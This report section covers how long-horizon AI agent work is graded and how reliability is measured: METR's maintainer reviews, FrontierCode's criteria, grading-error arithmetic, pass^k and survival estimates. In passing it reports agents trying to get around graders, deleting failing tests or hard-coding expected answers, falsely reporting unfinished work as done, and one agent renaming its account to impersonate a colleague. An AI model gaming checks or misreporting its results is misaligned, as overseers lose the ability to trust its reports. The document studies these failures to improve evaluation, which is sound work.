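### What each verifier can see

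Suppose an agent adds a refund button to an online shop. An evaluator could check the result in several ways.

| Verifier | How it would check the refund button | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden tests | Run the refund code on sample orders and compare the amounts | Cases that the test's author didn't think of, such as refunding an order twice |
| Check of the final state | Look in the database for the refund and for changes to other orders | Code that works but is hard to extend |
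| Agent using a browser | Click the button and look for a confirmation | Card numbers saved in a log that customers never see |
| Model applying a rubric | Read the new code and compare it with written criteria | Faults that appear only when the code runs |
| Expert | Judge the whole change, including how it fits the shop's plans | Details that take too long to check |

Hidden tests are cheap to run and give the same result every time. Checks of the final state can also catch damage outside the requested work. Peng and colleagues note that AppWorld, a benchmark of 750 tasks in nine simulated apps, uses them partly for this purpose. Such a check could fail an agent that pays the right bill but also deletes a contact. Experts can notice problems that nobody anticipated, but they cost far more and may disagree with each other.

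### Why larger work is harder to grade

An agent has few choices to make in a two-line fix, but in a larger piece of work it has to choose names, file layouts and how to divide up the code, and many combinations are valid. Tests taken from a pull request may accept only the maintainers' combination, because the maintainers wrote them to check one particular change.

OpenAI found both overly lenient and overly strict tests in SWE-Bench Pro. Engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks (34.1%) to be broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, their most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Most of the other broken tasks had tests that required details the task didn't state, or had a misleading description.

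Frontier models nevertheless reached a pass rate of 80.3%. A model that passed every sound task and every task with low-coverage tests would score only about 75%, so the best model must also have passed some of the unfair tasks, perhaps by guessing what the tests required or by reproducing the real fix from its training data.

Tests are also a poor measure of whether code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project. These qualities matter more in a project than in an isolated task because somebody has to build on the code later. A long run also gives an agent more time to look for a way around the grader. On SWE-Marathon, agents tried to get around it in 13.8% of runs.

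### METR compares tests with a full review

METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, is an early measurement of how much tests miss. It covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, 15 of them from the JavaScript library stdlib. The original developers took 20 minutes to four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks in a basic scaffold, without seeing the tests.

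The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and found that none could be merged without changes.

| Fault | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
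| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Passing submissions had about as many faults outside the core function as failing ones. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that passed, about a third of the time the original work took. The average for all 15 submissions was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for those that failed. So even the failed submissions might have saved a developer some time, if reviewing them took less than half an hour.

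Only four of the reviewed submissions had passed the tests. None of the four was fit to merge, but with so small a sample, the true share of passing submissions that are fit to merge could be as high as 60%. METR's staff also judged the submissions and made the time estimates themselves, instead of asking the projects' maintainers. Both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, so the same code might have been acceptable elsewhere.

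### Would the maintainers merge it?

METR's second study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), fixed several of these problems. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

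The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or with their own past decisions. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate scores 50%.

On the adjusted scale, the models scored about 24 points lower when graded by maintainers than when graded by tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, though based on the number of passing changes per model, the figure appears to be slightly above 40%.

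The adjustment corrects for good changes maintainers wrongly rejected, but not for bad ones they wrongly accepted. It also assumes that noise affects AI and human changes equally. But some gap would remain under almost any reasonable adjustment, since maintainers merged a third to a half of the passing AI changes, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The comparison doesn't show that the models were incapable of mergeable work. Human contributors usually revise their changes after feedback, while each model submitted once. Some rejections were for style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which better instructions might fix. In more serious cases, the change broke other code or didn't solve the problem at all.

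METR also checked whether the tests had failed valid changes. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, which covered only problems that a strong model kept failing. METR's maintainers could also reject a working change because they disliked the code, so their rejections are weak evidence that the tests were right.

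The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models may do better with maintainers, but people who judge their work as a whole still find it inadequate. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

### Writing down the maintainer's judgment in advance

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, pays maintainers to turn their standards into criteria that software can apply, which avoids the delay and expense of having them read every submission. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the benchmark, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task.

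FrontierCode combines several kinds of check:

- Hidden tests check the behavior. On complex tasks, a model first adapts the tests to the agent's code, so that a valid solution doesn't fail because of a function's name.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the original code. A test that passes before the fix doesn't detect the problem.
- Commands confirm that the project builds and follows its formatting rules.
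- Limits on files and lines catch agents that change more than they need to.
- A model reads the change and scores it against written criteria for code quality.

Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A submission that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition averages five runs per task and gives zero to any run in which the model looked up the solution online.

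In one task, the agent has to create a function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so Opus 4.8 scored zero. That score is harsh for an isolated task, but it makes sense for a project because somebody will probably change the function later.

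Lu and colleagues also have the maintainer test the criteria, first by playing a lazy programmer who tries to get a wrong solution accepted, then by writing an unusual but correct solution to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it. They report a rate of false positives (wrong solutions that pass) 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, though elsewhere they apply the same 81% to all grading errors. Outsiders can't easily check either claim, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them. Letting a model adapt the tests also creates a new risk that it will adapt one to accept a real fault.

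Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 27, 2026) describes larger tasks with 43% more blockers, and reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average than in version 1.1. It also puts more emphasis on "thoroughness", meaning requirements that an agent should be able to infer. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Agents on ChainSWE often failed later tasks because they had left out edits of this kind.

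| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |
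| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 points |

The eight models score within 11 points of one another on version 1.1 but span 28 points on version 2.0, which is harder and more strictly graded. Cognition changed the tasks and the criteria together, so the scores don't show how much of the wider spread comes from the grading.

Claude Fable 5.2 then raised the top score to 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026). The share of its submissions that clear every blocker must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher, because a submission that clears them all can still lose points for style. The score therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of its changes.

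Maintainers have not read each of those changes either. The criteria cover what the maintainer thought of beforehand, and maintainers miss things too. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition says its audits often found subtle faults in the merged code, including a security vulnerability.

FrontierCode's tasks are also still isolated, so an agent never has to extend its own earlier submission. That would be the most direct test of whether code that meets the criteria is good to build on.

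### How grading errors hide differences between agents

How often verifiers are wrong depends heavily on who wrote them and why. Peng and colleagues cite an audit by Huang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in the coding benchmark paper *DeepSWE*, in which an AI judge reviewed runs that verifiers had already graded. The judge's verdicts differed from those of hand-written tests of the software's behavior in 1.4% of cases, and from those of tests inherited from pull requests in 32.4%.

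The judge may have been wrong in some of these cases, so 32.4% is not exactly an error rate. But the figure is plausible given OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken.

To see what such a rate does to a comparison, suppose that a verifier gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the work is good or bad. If an agent's true success rate is p, its measured success rate is

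m = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

The measured difference between two agents is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. The table below shows this for an agent that truly succeeds on 60% of tasks and one that truly succeeds on 50%. The last column is the number of tasks each agent would have to attempt, once each, for the measured difference to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

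| Verifier's error rate | Better agent's score | Other agent's score | Measured gap | Tasks needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 10.0 points | About 200 |
| 1.4% | 59.7% | 50.0% | 9.7 points | About 210 |
| 32.4% | 53.5% | 50.0% | 3.5 points | About 1,600 |

With inherited tests, a 10-point gap between two agents shrinks to 3.5 points, and confirming the smaller gap takes nearly eight times as many tasks. Few benchmarks of long projects have even 200 tasks. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points, so the worse agent would score higher nearly a third of the time.

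Adding more tasks doesn't help if the verifier's error rate differs between agents. Suppose one agent correctly solves 60% of tasks and another solves 50%. If the tests wrongly reject 40% of the better agent's correct solutions but only 20% of the other's, and never accept a wrong one, the better agent scores 36% and the other 40%. A larger benchmark would only make this wrong ranking look more certain. This could happen if the weaker agent had seen the maintainers' fixes in training and had learned the function names that the tests require.

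The horizon residual measures how far whole-project success falls short of what the separate stages predict. Peng and colleagues warn that a verifier error rate of 32.4% could obscure a small residual, and they recommend publishing evidence of the verifier's accuracy along with any residual.

### Failures that nobody notices

Many people who leave agents running for hours or days have no independent verifier. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026), a software trainer, argues that this is why such runs seem to succeed. Gorman calls the problem "silent failing", where the agent fails at a task, reports success, and keeps building on the mistake. Gorman mentions agents that delete failing tests or write in the answers that tests expect, and also cites a web browser and a C compiler that agents built in long experiments, saying that neither worked.

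The effect could be large. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs and the owner notices a share d of the failures, the agent appears to succeed in

1 − (1 − p)d

of its runs. An agent that fails half the time looks 90% reliable to an owner who notices one failure in five.

Gorman gives no figures for how often failures go unnoticed, but some evidence supports the argument. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its version of the atlas database tool was finished, though the tool passed only 47% of the hidden tests. Anyone relying on that report would have counted the run as a success. Failures can go unnoticed even when the work passes its tests, as METR's reviews and OpenAI's low-coverage tasks show.

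However, many of the changes that METR's maintainers rejected did work. Their faults were in code quality, and such faults may slow later stages but are not silent failures in Gorman's sense. Overly strict benchmark tests also cause the opposite error by failing correct solutions. The argument therefore applies better to successes reported by the people who ran the agents than to scores from hidden tests that the agents can't edit.

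Gorman writes that there is no corroborated evidence of reliable long autonomous runs and good reason to think that nobody will ever achieve them with this kind of technology. But some long runs have clearly succeeded under independent checks, including one in which Claude Opus 4.7 produced a nearly perfect copy of gotree. Anthropic also reports that its newest models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalizing a proof means writing it so that a computer can check every step and reject the proof if it has a gap.

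These successes don't establish reliability, which would require a high success rate over many projects. They also come from work with an unusually good verifier, either an original program to compare with or a proof checker, and most projects have neither. But the successes are evidence against "ever", and so is GPT-6.1 Sol's much better result on atlas.

Gorman recommends exposing silent failures with mutation testing, which means deliberately breaking the finished code in small ways and rerunning its tests. If the tests still pass, they weren't checking that part of the code. An owner could also have an expert review a random sample of the runs that the agent reported as successful. If 10 out of 50 were broken, the share of broken runs among all the reported successes would probably be between 11% and 33%.

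## Measuring reliability across repeated runs and over time

An agent with a 90% success rate may fail on the same projects every time or at random, and its owner needs repeated runs to find out which. If it fails on the same projects, the owner can give those to somebody else, but if it fails at random, somebody has to check all of its work.

### Any attempt or every attempt

Two easily confused measures summarize repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits work where somebody can easily pick out the good attempt, such as writing a proof that a computer then checks, while pass^k suits work where every attempt needs to succeed.

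*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all k attempts, for customer service. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle, and the agent has to help while following the shop's rules. A program then compares the shop's database with the correct result. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

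If an agent has the same chance p of success in every attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

If each of eight independent attempts has a 90% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed, but all eight will succeed only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43).

These formulas apply to one task at a time. The table compares two agents that both average 90% on a set of ten tasks.

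| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always solves the same nine tasks and never the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Solves each of the ten tasks 90% of the time | 90% | 100% | 43% |

Applying the formula to the average would give 43% for both. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore calculate pass^k for each task separately and then average the results. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded:

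pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the estimated pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%. Raising 0.8 to the fifth power gives 33%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is too high on average.

Pass^k also depends on what counts as a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives agents partial credit and reports pass^3 with a pass mark of 0.75. Moving the mark to 0.70 or 0.80 barely changes the agents' ranking, but at 0.90 the rank correlation with the original ranking falls to 0.74.

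### Why repeated attempts are not independent

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analyzes 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds and at two settings, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks. Scores from single runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be luck. Scores varied even at the setting that should make a model's choices deterministic.

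The table shows results for two of their agents, along with the results we would expect if every task were equally hard for the agent and all attempts were independent.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@5 expected | pass^5 | pass^5 expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 88% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99% | 49.1% | 10% |

Each agent tends to fail again on tasks it has already failed. Retrying therefore helps much less, and consistent success is much more common, than the simple formula suggests. GPT-4o's retail results show the same pattern, since a 61% success rate on every task would have given a pass^8 of only 2%.

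Outside a benchmark, attempts can also be linked because the same ambiguous brief or outdated manual misleads the agent every time. In a continuing project, each attempt also starts with whatever the last one left behind, such as the script in *No Reset* that kept stopping at 130 contacts. Pass^k from freshly reset runs doesn't measure the effect of this leftover work.

Repeated runs can also show how a new model has improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on tasks from five types of business. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points depending on the type of business, but its pass@20, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, barely changed. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do.

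More runs can't make up for having too few tasks. If an evaluator runs M tasks N times each, the variance of the average score, as an estimate of how the agent would do on tasks of that kind in general, is

(τ² + σ²/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the agent's true success rates across tasks, and σ² is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error is 7.3 points. An evaluator who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would get 2.5 points, which is far too low. Similarly, testing an agent repeatedly on SWE-Milestone's seven codebases would leave a lot of uncertainty about how it would perform on an eighth codebase.

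### Reliability as tasks get longer

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Each model was supposed to attempt every task three times in each of two scaffolds, and 23,392 runs were completed. The averages below are for the simpler scaffold.

| Estimated human time | Average pass@1 |
| --- | --- |
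| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. In software, average partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent.

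Khanal and colleagues propose four measures. One is partial credit, a weighted share of completed subtasks much like the one in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. The other three are meant to measure decay, variance and breakdown, but all three have problems.

Khanal and colleagues define the *reliability decay curve* as pass^k at each task length, but they plot pass@1, so the plotted curves show how average success falls, not how consistency falls. They also conclude that success falls faster than a constant chance of failure per step would predict. They assume that a medium task has about twice as many steps as a short one, and a long task about four times as many. Under that assumption, six of the ten models did worse than predicted on medium tasks but eight did better than predicted on long ones, so the evidence for faster decay is mixed.

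The *variance amplification factor* divides the variance of results on longer tasks by the variance on shorter ones. It was above 2.3 for the four strongest models and below 1.3 for the rest. The average success rates alone nearly reproduce these values, though Khanal and colleagues call a high value a sign of capability. The variance of pass-or-fail results is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it is highest when p is 50%.

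| Model | Success on shorter tasks | Success on longer tasks | Reported factor | Factor from averages alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

A model whose score falls from 94% to 83% gets a high factor because its score has moved closer to 50%. The variance is also measured across tasks, not across repeated runs of one task, so the factor doesn't help much in judging whether repeated runs agree.

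The *meltdown onset point* is supposed to mark the moment when an agent stops working coherently. It uses the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of those calls that used tool i. A meltdown begins when H first exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier. DeepSeek V3, one of the best models overall, had the highest meltdown rate, at 19% of the longest tasks. Khanal and colleagues think that strong models try ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control.

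A simpler explanation may be that the measure mostly detects agents that use a variety of tools. Five calls can exceed the threshold of 1.711 bits only if they use at least four different tools. An agent could exceed it during routine work by listing a folder, reading a file, writing a new version and running the tests. An agent stuck repeating one command has an entropy of zero and would never be flagged.

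The second scaffold let agents keep notes, which appeared in the prompt at every turn. It hurt six of the ten models on longer tasks and helped none. But each run had a limit of 120,000 input tokens, and resending notes counts toward that limit, so notes might do better with a larger one.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Success rates, even when measured over repeated runs, leave out much of what engineers mean by reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) draws on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to define twelve measures of reliability in four dimensions.

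| Dimension | What evaluators compare or count |
| --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions and costs across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Success with and without tool failures, changed data formats or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual results |
| Safety | Broken rules and the severity of the harm |

Outcome consistency, for example, is the average across tasks of

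(2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on the task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with five runs per task. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. (They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.)

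Over two years of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, though accuracy rose substantially. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. Most handled tool failures well, but rewording an instruction still changed many models' results. Recent models broke rules much less often, and their confidence more closely matched their average success rate. On GAIA, however, they were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures.

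Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more. The formula could also explain the result, because it gives a perfect consistency score to a model that never solves a task and 0.36 to one that solves it 80% of the time. Pass^k avoids this problem by counting only successes.

The study is good evidence that a more accurate agent isn't necessarily more reliable. It is less relevant to long projects, because agents had at most ten minutes per task, and Rabanser and colleagues list reliability over sessions of hours or days as an open question.

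### Measures for continuing work

A project owner who leaves an agent in charge for months can't rerun the project eight times. Several other measures suit this situation better, but researchers have mostly tried them on short tasks or in a limited form.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Use so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to first uncorrected failure | Hours or stages until an error that the agent doesn't repair | Survival curves for short episodes, and proposals for longer work |
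| Interventions per unit of work | Human corrections divided by hours worked or stages accepted | Counts of requests for help in a trial of real businesses |
| Recovery rate | Errors repaired before they do harm, divided by all errors | Analysis of failed runs only |
| Severity of the worst failure | The most harmful result in a stated number of runs | Severity ratings on short tasks |
| Reported failures | Failures the agent reports, divided by all its failures | Confidence ratings after short tasks |

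**Time to failure.** Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this measure requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions, and that researchers have settled none of these for agents. For a project, one workable definition of an uncorrected failure is an error that is still in the work when a later stage or a client relies on that work.

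Some projects will end before anything goes wrong, and leaving them out would make the agent look worse than it is. Medical researchers handle the same problem with the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For each period, it takes the number of projects still running without a failure (n) and the number that fail in that period (d), and multiplies the survival rates:

S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Suppose an agent starts ten projects. One fails in the first week and two finish as planned, which leaves seven. If one of the seven fails in the second week, the estimated chance of a project running for two weeks without failing is 9/10 × 6/7, or 77%.

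*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this method to episodes of up to 20 steps. The event is the first time an agent makes a claim that ends the episode. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes forecasting how long an agent can keep working reliably, but labels its survival curves a hypothesis.

A count of an agent's requests for human help, like GPT-6.2 Astra's 21 in Andon Labs' trial, is more useful when divided by the amount of work done and reported separately from corrections that people made unprompted. A low number of corrections can mean that the agent did well or that nobody was checking its work.

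In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to the error that caused it. The typical error occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response undid the damage.

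In one illustrative run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

These results don't measure how often agents recover, because the study included only failures, and runs in which an agent repaired its mistake would usually have succeeded. Measuring a recovery rate requires counting the errors in successful runs too. Wang and colleagues also estimate that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In many of the others, the fault was in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again.

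Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rate the severity of each broken rule as low, medium or high. They left safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. The worst failure an evaluator sees also depends on the number of runs. Running 26 tasks five times gives 130 runs, which have only a 12% chance of including a failure that happens once in a thousand runs.

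**Self-reports.** After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was. One of their measures compares every successful run with every failed run and calculates how often the agent was more confident about the successful one. Guessing would give 50%. A high figure may only show that the agent has learned which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises this problem for software that predicts failures during a run. An owner needs to know whether a particular run has gone wrong, and testing that requires comparing successful and failed runs of the same task.

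### What it costs to show reliability

An evaluator who wants to show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time needs 59 runs without a failure. An agent with a success rate of exactly 95% would succeed in n runs in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59.

Deng and colleagues report an average cost of $88.22 to take Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code through one of SWE-Milestone's codebases.

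| Success rate to show | Runs needed with no failures | Cost for one codebase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | $2,600 |
| 95% | 59 | $5,200 |
| 99% | 299 | $26,400 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | $264,000 |

If one run fails, the evaluator needs 93 runs instead of 59 to support the same 95% claim. An agent with a true success rate of 95% has only about a 5% chance of completing 59 runs without a failure. To have an even chance, it would need a true success rate of about 98.8%.

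Even a perfect result would apply only to that codebase. Running 59 randomly chosen projects once each would take about as much computing and support a much broader claim, but someone would have to build and check them all.

Human time can cost more than computing. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work, or nearly $1 million at $300 an hour, if everyone succeeds. If only about half of the attempts succeeded, as in METR's original study, getting two successful attempts per task could take more than 6,000 hours.

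### Cheaper designs

An evaluator can start runs from checkpoints to repeat only the stages that matter most, as in the protocol for measuring the horizon residual. SWE-Milestone has 14 milestones per codebase on average, so if costs are spread evenly, one milestone costs about $6 and 59 attempts at it cost about $370. But clean checkpoints remove the agent's own earlier mistakes, so scores from them can be far higher than scores from running the milestones in sequence, as they were on SWE-Milestone.

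Starting a test from code the agent wrote keeps the agent's earlier mistakes in the test. However, 20 continuations from one saved state share the same history, so they are closer to 20 runs of one task than to 20 projects. An evaluator needs saved states from many separate runs.

In **sequential testing**, an evaluator checks the results after each run and stops once they are conclusive. In the 59-run test, this means stopping at the first failure. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would first fail after five runs on average, which would cost about $440.

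The evaluator can save more by asking only which of two success rates, such as 95% and 80%, better fits the results. A standard method for this is the sequential probability ratio test. Each success adds ln(0.95/0.80) = 0.17 to a running total, and each failure subtracts ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the test ends when the total reaches about 2.94 (a pass) or −2.94 (a fail). Eighteen successes in a row are enough to pass, at a cost of about $1,600.

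Passing means the results fit a 95% success rate much better than an 80% one. An agent with a true rate of 90% could well pass too, so passing doesn't show that the true rate is at least 95%. The evaluator also has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because someone who keeps checking and stops when the results look good will get too many favorable results.

An agent's owner can also measure its reliability through monitored deployment, which means giving it real work, having people watch it, and recording every failure. The work is useful in itself, and the conditions are realistic. If failures happen at a constant rate and none occurs in T hours, the rate is below about 3/T per hour with 95% confidence. To support a claim of less than one failure per 100 hours, the agent would need to run for about 300 hours without a failure.

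With this design, evaluators don't control the tasks. People may give the agent the easiest work, and they may miss failures that a hidden test would catch. A serious mistake also causes real damage.

Monitoring can distort the result. People step in when the agent seems about to fail, so the record doesn't show what would have happened without them. A survival curve that treats these projects as if they had ended for unrelated reasons will overestimate the agent's reliability. Counting every intervention as a failure will underestimate it, since the agent might have fixed some of the mistakes itself. Reporting both figures would give a range, but finding out where the agent falls within it requires sometimes letting the agent continue without intervention, preferably in a copy of the project where its mistakes can't hurt anyone.

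## Whether benchmark scores predict performance in real work

Hardly anyone publishes a full record of the jobs they gave an agent and how each one turned out. Partial substitutes include a benchmark made from freelance jobs, usage figures from AI companies, and accounts of individual large projects. In these sources, agents do much worse than their ordinary benchmark scores suggest in some kinds of work and much better in others.

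### Paid freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* mostly from jobs that people had already done for money. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online job marketplace, and bought samples of their past projects. After filtering these and adding some work from elsewhere, they had 240 projects, including building designs, animated videos, web games, sound effects and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours.

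An agent gets the client's brief and input files and submits its work once. Three people compare the work with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority judges the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues had tried written criteria for each project, but found that a design could meet all of them and still fall short of professional standards.

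In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, scored 2.5%, or about six projects. About 18% of submissions had corrupt or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for the model, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Fable 5.2 scores less than four points higher than Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 2.0, but it completes about twice as many freelance projects on the index. Coding scores would not have predicted this jump, perhaps partly because much of the work on the index involves images, sound or three-dimensional models, which coding benchmarks don't test.

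The index also leaves out a lot of remote work, covering 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a site's search ranking), and work that is hard to display on their grading website (such as back-end software). They also excluded tutoring and other jobs that require talking to the client, and jobs done in a team, such as project management. Every project is an isolated task, in which no client changes the brief or asks for a second version.

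The grading may also be less reliable than it looks. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in 2025, but almost every submission failed, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of submissions at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex, and at a score of 41.3% evaluators face far more close decisions. Evaluators took 11 minutes on average in 2025, so they could easily have missed a fault that a client would discover only when using the work.

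### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI has published data on tasks that its own staff give to coding agents, and its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the method. The data come from real sessions across the research organization, which includes people who manage projects or build infrastructure. An AI classifier looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The analysis leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain.

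A follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), updated the method and compared March with October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
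| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). An average success rate for "research tasks" is therefore a poor guide for a team that mostly does one of these types of work.

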